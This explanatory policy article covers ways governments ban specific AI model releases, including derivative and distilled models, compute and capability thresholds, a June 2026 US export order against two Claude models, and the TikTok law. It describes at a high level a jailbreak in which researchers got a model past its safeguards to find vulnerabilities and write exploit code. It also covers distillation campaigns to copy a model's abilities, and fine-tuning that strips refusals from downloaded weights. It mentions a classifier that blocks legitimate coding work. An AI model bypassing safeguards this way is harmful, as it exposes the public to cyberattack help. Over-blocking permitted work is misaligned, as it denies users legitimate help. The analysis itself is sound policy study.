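# Prohibiting the release of specific AI models: named bans and capability thresholds

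## What it means to prohibit a model release

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behavior comes mostly from training rather than from rules that programmers write. During training, the developer feeds the program large amounts of data and adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called weights, to improve its outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

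Releasing a model means making it usable by people outside the developer. Governments have begun to prohibit the release of particular models, sometimes by naming a model or its developer and sometimes by covering every model above a technical threshold. The reach of a ban depends on how users get the model and whether anyone can distinguish the banned model from a modified copy.

### Hosted access and published weights

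With hosted access, the model runs on the provider's servers and its weights stay there. Users send requests to it through an app, a website or a programming interface (a channel for requests from other software). A developer can instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. People often call these models "open source", but most of their developers keep the training code and data private, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written for policymakers. Some providers also let customers train a hosted model further. The customized version still runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can switch it off.

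Lawmakers have to decide which of these acts count as a release. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most capable ("frontier") models, uses the word "deploy". The version signed in December 2025, listed in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as training and testing. The amended text from the New York State Senate covers only making a model available to a third party. It excludes access mainly for development or evaluation, so a company can give a model to outside testers without deploying it.

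A provider that hosts a model has many ways to intervene after release, so a government that can compel the provider can stop access to the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes setting access according to a model's capabilities, lists monitoring use, revoking a customer's access and discontinuing the model among these interventions. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its Claude models, and by the next day the company had shut off both to all customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

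Published weights are different because every download creates a copy that the developer does not control. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report* considers this a significant barrier for many casual users with bad intentions, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision. Leaked or stolen weights are just as hard to recall.

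The form of release also affects safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and hosts add filters on requests and answers. The filters stay on the host's servers, so a downloaded copy runs without them. The copy keeps its trained refusals, but further training can remove them, and Tse and colleagues note that even training on harmless data can accidentally weaken them. They add that the largest models take so much hardware and expertise to run and retrain that, for now, mainly well-resourced actors could misuse them this way. Open weights also have benefits that would be lost under a ban. Outsiders can audit the model, and users can run it on their own machines without sending private data to anyone.

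### Derivative models and distillation

A ban on a model has to define what counts as that model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, used a workable test for derivative models. A model derives from another if it starts with the other's weights and then undergoes further training, compression or merging, which combines the weights of several models. Models that share only a design or some code don't count as derivatives.

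Suppose a government bans the release of Heron, an invented open-weight model with 70 billion weights, and someone who already has a copy compresses it. Heron's developer stored each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the model takes up about 140 gigabytes. Quantizing it, here by rounding each weight to 4 bits, reduces that to about 35 gigabytes, which fits on much cheaper hardware. A filter that searches for the exact original file will miss the compressed one, although the two models behave much alike and few people would call them different models.

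A company then trains the compressed Heron further on computer code and sells the result under its own name. The US company Cursor did something similar with its coding model Composer 2, which it built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says Cursor continued Kimi's training on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the model's origin after users spotted references to Kimi. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base.

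Whether Composer 2 still counts as Kimi depends on the test. It is a derivative model because it inherited Kimi's weights, but European regulators look at how much computation the modifier added. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that under the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. By Robinson's figure, Cursor used about three times the original amount, or about nine times the EU threshold. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that later training by the original provider never produces a new model under the EU guidelines, so if Moonshot had done the same training itself, the result would have counted as the same model.

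In the Heron example, a third developer now sends many questions to the company's coding product and trains its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The "student" model picks up skills from its "teacher" but none of its weights, so it falls outside the inheritance test even if it can do most of what Heron did. Distillation does not require downloading the teacher. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic of large campaigns, spread over many accounts, that aimed to copy abilities such as reasoning and coding from its hosted models. New York's legislators at first counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing to produce it cost more than $5 million. They removed that provision in the 2026 amendment, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

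Technical tests can trace some of this ancestry. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) presents a method that closely matched compressed copies to their source without access to the weights. The match weakened slightly after further training and more after merging. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) used a different method to link a merged model to all three of its parents, but those parents were already known. Someone evading a ban would try to hide them, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes how to make such tracing work on modified models as an open problem. Distillation is harder to trace through weights because the student has none of the teacher's. One possible clue is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the teacher's text, which researchers have detected in students trained on that text.

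Existing records often don't show which model another was derived from. Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), and uploaders can leave the parent-model field blank. *modelDNA* cites an earlier survey that found no documented parent for more than 60% of models.

### Named prohibitions, threshold rules and designation

A named prohibition identifies a model, product or company in its text. One example from outside AI models is the US law against the video app TikTok. The House version of April 2024, in AGORA's *21st Century Peace through Strength Act, Division D* (2024), covers applications operated by "ByteDance, Ltd." or "TikTok". It also covers subsidiaries and successors that a foreign adversary controls, and entities that any of these companies own or control. The names make the main target clear, and the broader wording addresses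 the possibility that a company will reorganize. A similar ban on a model would need to cover compressed and retrained copies.

A threshold rule applies to every model above a stated line. One example is S. 2938, a 2025 US Senate bill. As quoted by Congress.wiki, it provides that "No person may deploy an advanced artificial intelligence system" in commerce without complying with a federal testing program. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a system is "advanced" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and the fine is at least $1 million for each day of violation.

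That line is a compute threshold, set by the amount of computation used in training and counted in operations such as single additions or multiplications. A common way to estimate this amount is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. If Heron's developer trained its 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, the total would be about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, below both the Senate bill's line and the EU's line of 10^25. Compute thresholds appeal to regulators largely because a developer can make this calculation before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds in general as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

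The compromise is imperfect because computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes several ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold, such as building on an existing model or letting a model compute for longer when it answers. It concludes that compute thresholds work as an early screen but do not govern what happens after training. Derivative models also raise the question of which computation to count. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, counts the original training run and any later substantial modification, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Retraining Heron could therefore bring it closer to the threshold, but a distilled student would apparently start its own count from zero, however much computation went into its teacher.

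A capability threshold is defined by what tests show a model can do. The EU's AI Act classes a model as a "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which regulators assess with technical tools and benchmarks, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. A model above the 10^25 compute line is presumed to have these capabilities. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Models in this class are subject to extra duties but are not banned. By contrast, under New York's RAISE Act, as signed in 2025, a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a weapon of mass destruction that kills or seriously injures a hundred people. The prohibition depended on both a compute line, which defined frontier models, and a judgment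 about danger.

Testing capability measures danger more directly than counting operations does, but it requires a model to test and some agreement on the tests. The result can also depend on whether the testers leave the safeguards on. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues argue that a test result should trigger action earlier, since no host remains to catch misuse after release.

Many rules combine naming with a general standard. The legislature writes the standard, and an authority later decides that a particular model or company falls under it, a step known as designation. Besides listing names, the TikTok law lets the President add a company controlled by a foreign adversary after finding that it poses a significant threat to national security. The President must first give public notice and report to Congress at least 30 days ahead. The European Commission can designate a model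 below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic was also of this mixed kind, since the Commerce Department applied general export rules to named models by letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department could later publish technical parameters for the whole industry. Until an authority does something like that, other developers have to guess which models are restricted. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four members of Congress asked whether other available models had the same capability and what guidance their developers could rely on.

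### When a prohibition holds

Whether a government should ban a model is separate from whether the ban holds. Here, "holds" covers four questions, which can have different answers for the same ban.

A prohibition can cover fewer or more models than intended. A ban on Heron that leaves out derivative models may not cover a compressed copy of it. A compute threshold can miss a small but dangerous model and catch a large one that poses no particular danger.

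**Do those bound by it comply?** This depends partly on whom the ban binds. The TikTok law's central prohibition applies to the app stores and hosting companies between a developer and its users, and the law rules out enforcement against individual users. Every company could obey such a law while people kept using copies they already had.

**How much access or substitution remains?** After a ban, people may keep using the model or switch to another that does the same thing. Such substitution can defeat the ban's purpose even if nobody breaks the ban. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot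 performed comparably. On that measure, banning only the closed model would have left close substitutes available to download.

**Does it survive courts and changes of policy?** A court can strike down a ban, or the government that issued it can withdraw it. The Commerce Department withdrew its June 2026 order after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Even a short lapse can matter for an open-weight model, because if the developer publishes the weights during that time, a later ban can restrict new downloads and commercial use but cannot remove the copies people have already made.

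## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an order that was the first US export control on access to an AI model. Ten days earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any compulsory licensing of such models. The Commerce Department withdrew Lutnick's order after 18 days.

### From voluntary review to shutdown

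The executive order of June 2 directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of frontier models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early use, according to S&P Global (2026). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recounts that Trump had dropped a plan for a 90-day window after industry leaders warned that it would slow American companies relative to China. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It gave security officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for deciding which models the review should cover, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. That deadline fell in August, so in June the government had no agreed test for a dangerous model.

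Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable went on general sale with filters meant to block help with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity program. Before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations, which together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

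Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published by Transformer, quotes an official who told Axios that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. By midnight it had disabled both models worldwide.

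Anthropic staff met officials almost daily over the next two weeks. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again to let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it did not mention Fable. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable the next day. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos to more of its Glasswing partners, so officials still had influence over who could use that model after the license requirement ended.

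Lutnick attached terms to the withdrawal. Anthropic had committed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Lawyers at Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the order, note that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and promises no notice, hearing or appeal.

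### Two named models and every foreign national

Under Lutnick's June 12 letter, Anthropic needed a license before it could transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organization incorporated outside the United States. The requirement therefore covered transfers to a programmer in Toronto, a French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, and Anthropic's own foreign researchers. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

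The order restricted access by foreign persons, so it did not apply to an American criminal planning a cyberattack. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis calls this a strange security filter because it left such a criminal's access intact while denying access to specialists defending critical infrastructure in allied countries. The R Street Institute adds that nothing in the order stopped an American from querying Fable and forwarding the answers abroad.

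The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. New users typically give an email address and fill in a form that does not ask about citizenship. A provider can estimate a user's location from the internet connection, but a virtual private network easily disguises it, and a user in San Francisco may not be a US citizen. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and faced penalties for any mistake, so it switched the models off for everyone.

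The government may well have wanted that result. According to press reports that Christakis cites, it first asked Anthropic to pull the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans. Christakis argues that officials then used export control, which distinguishes between Americans and foreigners, because it was the only strong legal tool they could apply immediately. Emergency economic powers would have required the President to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to ordering production than to stopping a sale, and no US agency has a general power to recall AI software. This reading fits the known sequence of events and counts against the claim that Washington had aimed a "kill switch" at Europe, which was common among European politicians that week.

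Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Naming both Fable and Mythos closed one easy loophole, since a ban on Fable alone would have left the same underlying model in use as Mythos. But the two products carried different risks, because Fable had strong safeguards and a very large number of public users, while Mythos had weaker safeguards and a short list of vetted users. The Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, but that does not explain why Commerce restricted Mythos, whose users already had access to most of what Fable's filters blocked.

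Concern about who was using Mythos would explain the order better. Semafor reported that US officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The partial approval of June 26 also fits this explanation. Commerce let the less protected model return first, to approved American institutions, and kept the more protected one off the market because anyone could sign up for it.

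Compliance with the order was complete because both models were available only through hosted access. Some of the people who lost access were working on safety. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models at the time.

Competitors offered substitutes. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the shutdown and promoted it as free of borders. Sakana, a Japanese developer, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as responses to the order, but a frontier model cannot be trained overnight, so the order can have changed little except their timing and marketing.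 The launches show that competitors expected buyers to care about losing access, but not how many customers switched.

### "Is informed" letters and the grounds for this one

Under US export controls, an exporter normally checks a list to see whether a product needs a license for a given destination. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. No entry on the list covered Fable or Mythos. BIS had created an entry for model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

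BIS can use an "is informed" letter to require a license for certain transactions without a list entry. The bureau notifies the company privately, and the requirement takes effect at once, with no public notice or comment period. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often as a first step toward a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters concerned specific customers who might be involved in weapons programs. In its letter to Anthropic, BIS treated every foreign customer as a risk, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.

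BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had gone through no interagency review and that the rules did not require one. Commerce can issue an "is informed" letter without approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, so it could impose the export license requirement alone, although those departments normally review license applications.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or use in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for this in the models' reported hacking abilities. But the section concerns a short list of countries, while the license requirement applied worldwide. Commerce could answer that a ban limited to Chinese addresses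 would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from France. That is a reasonable argument for a broad rule on a hosted service, but a weaker one for barring Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company knows.

The other ground was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of the 2018 act that authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce had never used this power, according to an export-control expert cited in Dawn. It gave Lutnick a basis for controlling a new technology before BIS had written a rule for it. But the power covers exports, so Commerce still had to show that giving someone access to a model was an export.

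Commerce relied on the deemed-export rule for people inside the United States. Under section 734.13(b) of the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an American chip company that shows controlled designs to a Chinese engineer in its Texas office has exported them to China under this rule. Applied to Anthropic, the rule would make a French employee's use of Mythos in San Francisco an export to France.

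Anthropic could apply for licenses through BIS's online system, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. That might have been workable for its employees and a few dozen partners, but it was unworkable for a public product because the company did not know which users needed a license.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is hardly a release, since the user never sees the model's weights or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that does not reveal the technology inside. BIS also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software on someone else's servers is not an export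 if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law already covered it.

Commerce would probably reply that a foreign laboratory with only access to a model can use distillation to get much of what the weights would give it. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this danger, because it has repeatedly warned about Chinese developers itself.

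A Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code for computers to run. The regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to something like the source. The essay argues that if the possibility of laborious reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make providing model access one. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may recover more of a model's value than reverse engineering recovers of a program's. But distillation requires a very large number of queries, so the risk might justify limits on bulk use. It does little to show that Anthropic exports its model every time someone abroad uses it.

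*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), raises another theory, that the models' answers are the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. Instructions for using controlled hacking tools might qualify, and the user plainly receives them. This theory doesn't require the weights to leave the server, but it does not match what Commerce did. Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Most answers from a general-purpose model have nothing to do with such items. Rozenshtein writes that to justify a total ban on this ground, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether they were.

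Commerce's position is strongest on the weights. Rozenshtein describes them as the actual item of technology, so giving a foreign employee direct access to them is probably a deemed export. Restricting that access would have affected the few people who handle the files and not ordinary users, but it could have shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that such a ban locks most engineers at US laboratories out of their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because foreign-born citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rules.

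Anthropic could also invoke the exception in section 734.7, which excludes widely disseminated software from the regulations. Harvard Law Review considers this argument plausible. Fable had been on sale to the general public for three days. Commerce would have trouble objecting that Anthropic had only offered a service and never published the software behind it. If using Fable does not give the public the software, it is hard to see how using it releases the software to a foreigner. The exception would help less with Mythos, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners.

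A court nearly had to decide these questions after Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal district court in Washington on June 23. Legion's product depended on models from Anthropic, which was not a party to the suit, and its developers included Canadians working from Canada. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime, describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that the models counted as "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from certain controls.

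Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped *Legion Legaltech v. United States* once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court therefore never ruled on whether the order was lawful. Judging by the published arguments, Commerce would probably have struggled to defend the ban on ordinary users. But an order that lasts less than three weeks can end before a judge rules on it, and the government remains free to make the same claim again.

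### The dispute over the evidence

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's summary, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Press reports identify the partner as Amazon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In his account, the administration issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort.

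Kessler defended the decision in less detail. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the White House beforehand, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center for AI.

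Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown. The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a body of code and fix any flaws. It said the flaws found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

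After two weeks of work with Amazon and the government, Anthropic published more detail. The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several vulnerabilities, and in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. The first statement had not mentioned this code. Anthropic then tried to reproduce the results with less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

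Both accounts come from interested parties, since the administration had to justify a drastic decision and Anthropic wanted to put its product back on sale. The limited outside evidence leans toward Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting the company. The R Street Institute quotes a researcher who had reviewed the findings as saying that Amazon's team had asked "questions normal defenders would ask AI". Christakis cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later came to see the document behind the alarm as misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

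Still, Anthropic's comparison shows only that an attacker gained little from the particular results in Amazon's report. The government also had to consider how far someone could push the same technique. Fable and Mythos are the same model, and only Fable's safeguards keep the general public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to sell openly. An official who learned of a hole in those safeguards had reason to worry about what else might get through. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. Neither Sacks nor Kessler is reported to have offered evidence to the contrary.

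The official quoted by Axios gave a third explanation, saying the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defenses. If the purpose was to gain time, it mattered little whether Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Commerce never said publicly which of these concerns was decisive.

### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic's technical answer was a better classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses and blocks the ones that look dangerous. The company says the new version stops the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well the classifier stops other techniques.

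To catch more bad requests, a classifier has to treat more borderline requests as bad. Anthropic had already set Fable's filters to block many harmless questions as a safety margin. It acknowledges that the new classifier flags legitimate coding and debugging work more often than before, but gives no figure for the increase. Even a low error rate can affect many people, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose users send a million coding requests a day and 100 of them use the Amazon technique. A classifier that blocks 99% of those 100 lets one through. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests, it interrupts almost 10,000 of them.

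When Fable blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so a programmer still gets help. But according to Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 is also one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, the change introduced before the order ended made Fable somewhat less useful and may have done little to keep the information from attackers.

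According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This judgment carries less weight because Anthropic is the source for it. It is still awkward for Commerce, since CAISI is part of that department and Kessler had named it as the place where such assessments happen. The earlier safeguards could still have had a serious gap, but CAISI's good opinion of them makes the lack of an explanation for the order more conspicuous.

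### Judgments on the order's legitimacy

Much of the criticism concerned secrecy. BIS does not publish its "is informed" letters, and the public could read this one only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* observes that the letter contained the regulation's language about military intelligence and nothing about cybersecurity or a jailbreak. A week after the shutdown, the government had given no official explanation, according to a press report posted by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. Anthropic therefore had to work out from conversations what it was supposed to fix, and its customers could not tell how long they would be without the product or whether to rebuild on another one.

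Critics also objected that the government had singled out one firm. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the law should treat like cases alike, and that if advanced hacking ability was the problem, Anthropic was not the only company selling it. The choice looked worse because the government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic was fighting that label in court when the letter came. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the export order by writing that each day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out.

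There is an innocent explanation for the difference in treatment. Semafor describes Fable as having briefly been the most powerful AI model widely available to consumers, so a failure of its safeguards could have exposed more than a failure of GPT-5.5's. Hegseth's remark is evidence of hostility in the administration, but he did not write the order. By giving no reasons, Commerce lost the ability to show that it would have treated another company the same way.

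A week before the order, the administration had issued a memorandum intended to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which the US military depends. The order then forced Anthropic to cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country that relies on others for its technology can find itself "unplugged overnight".

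Some of the same critics accept that a government needs to be able to act quickly. Transformer argues that private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears, but objects to how arbitrary this decision was. Christakis suspects that European authorities would have felt the same pressure to intervene if they had received a credible warning of this kind. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass presented the two weeks between the order and the partial approval as proof of diligence. Anthropic itself wants a statute that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process. Two days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing.

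The government had good reason to act quickly on the first weekend, since a public rule with a comment period takes months, and waiting would have been reckless if the Amazon report had been as serious as Sacks claimed. Its later conduct is harder to defend. Officials could have kept the technical details secret and still told the public what kind of risk they saw, set an expiry date for the order, and stated what would end it sooner. Instead, Lutnick left the requirement in force until further notice. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, argues that no fix is ever permanent or foolproof, which is a reason to doubt that a technical repair can serve as the condition for lifting such an order. He also sees no clearly better choice between strict controls, which push buyers toward foreign products, and loose ones, which let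 the technology reach adversaries.

Congress did not settle the matter either. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy was being made through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

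### GPT-5.6: a restriction without an order

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners. It had previewed the model's capabilities to the government, which asked it to start with a small group and knew who the partners were. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a "short-term step" toward wider release in the coming weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future models.

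Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as the administration extending its restrictions to OpenAI. The effect on the public was similar, since most people could use neither company's newest model that day. The legal position was different because OpenAI had received a request, which it could in theory have refused, and there was no license requirement to challenge in court. OpenAI's customers also had less to lose, since nobody had yet built a business on GPT-5.6, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product already in use.

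The request weakens the charge that the government restricted only Anthropic, though OpenAI got gentler treatment. It also shows how the June 12 letter changed the voluntary review that Trump had set up ten days earlier. At the hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

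## The US law against TikTok

Two years before the Commerce Department restricted the two Claude models through a private letter, Congress used a public statute against TikTok, the short-video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. President Joe Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act on April 24, 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The Justice Department then declined to enforce it for a year, until new investors took over most of TikTok's US business.

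In August 2020 Trump used emergency economic powers to prohibit transactions with ByteDance, but federal courts blocked the prohibitions before they took effect. The courts found that he had exceeded those powers, according to the Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). ByteDance spent the next two years negotiating a security agreement with the government. Officials rejected its final offer, largely because they could not check whether the company was keeping its promises. Congress then acted by large bipartisan majorities, 352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate.

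### Two named companies and a general route

The Act bars companies from distributing, maintaining or updating a covered app in the United States. Its text in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* names ByteDance, so it also applies to the company's other apps, such as the video editor CapCut. TikTok objected that CapCut collected no user data and gave China nothing to manipulate. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, answered that the government's concerns were about ByteDance, so the Act had to cover all of the company's businesses.

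The same wording would cover a chatbot that ByteDance ran for American users. It would probably not cover an American company that downloaded a ByteDance model's weights and ran them on its own servers, because ByteDance would not be operating the app.

The President can designate another company only if it is controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea and has more than a million monthly users. Its app must also let people create accounts and share content with one another, and sites mainly for product or travel reviews are exempt. A chatbot such as DeepSeek's would probably fall outside this definition, since its users talk to the model, not to each other. If a court had struck down the part of the law that names TikTok, the President could still have designated TikTok under these general rules.

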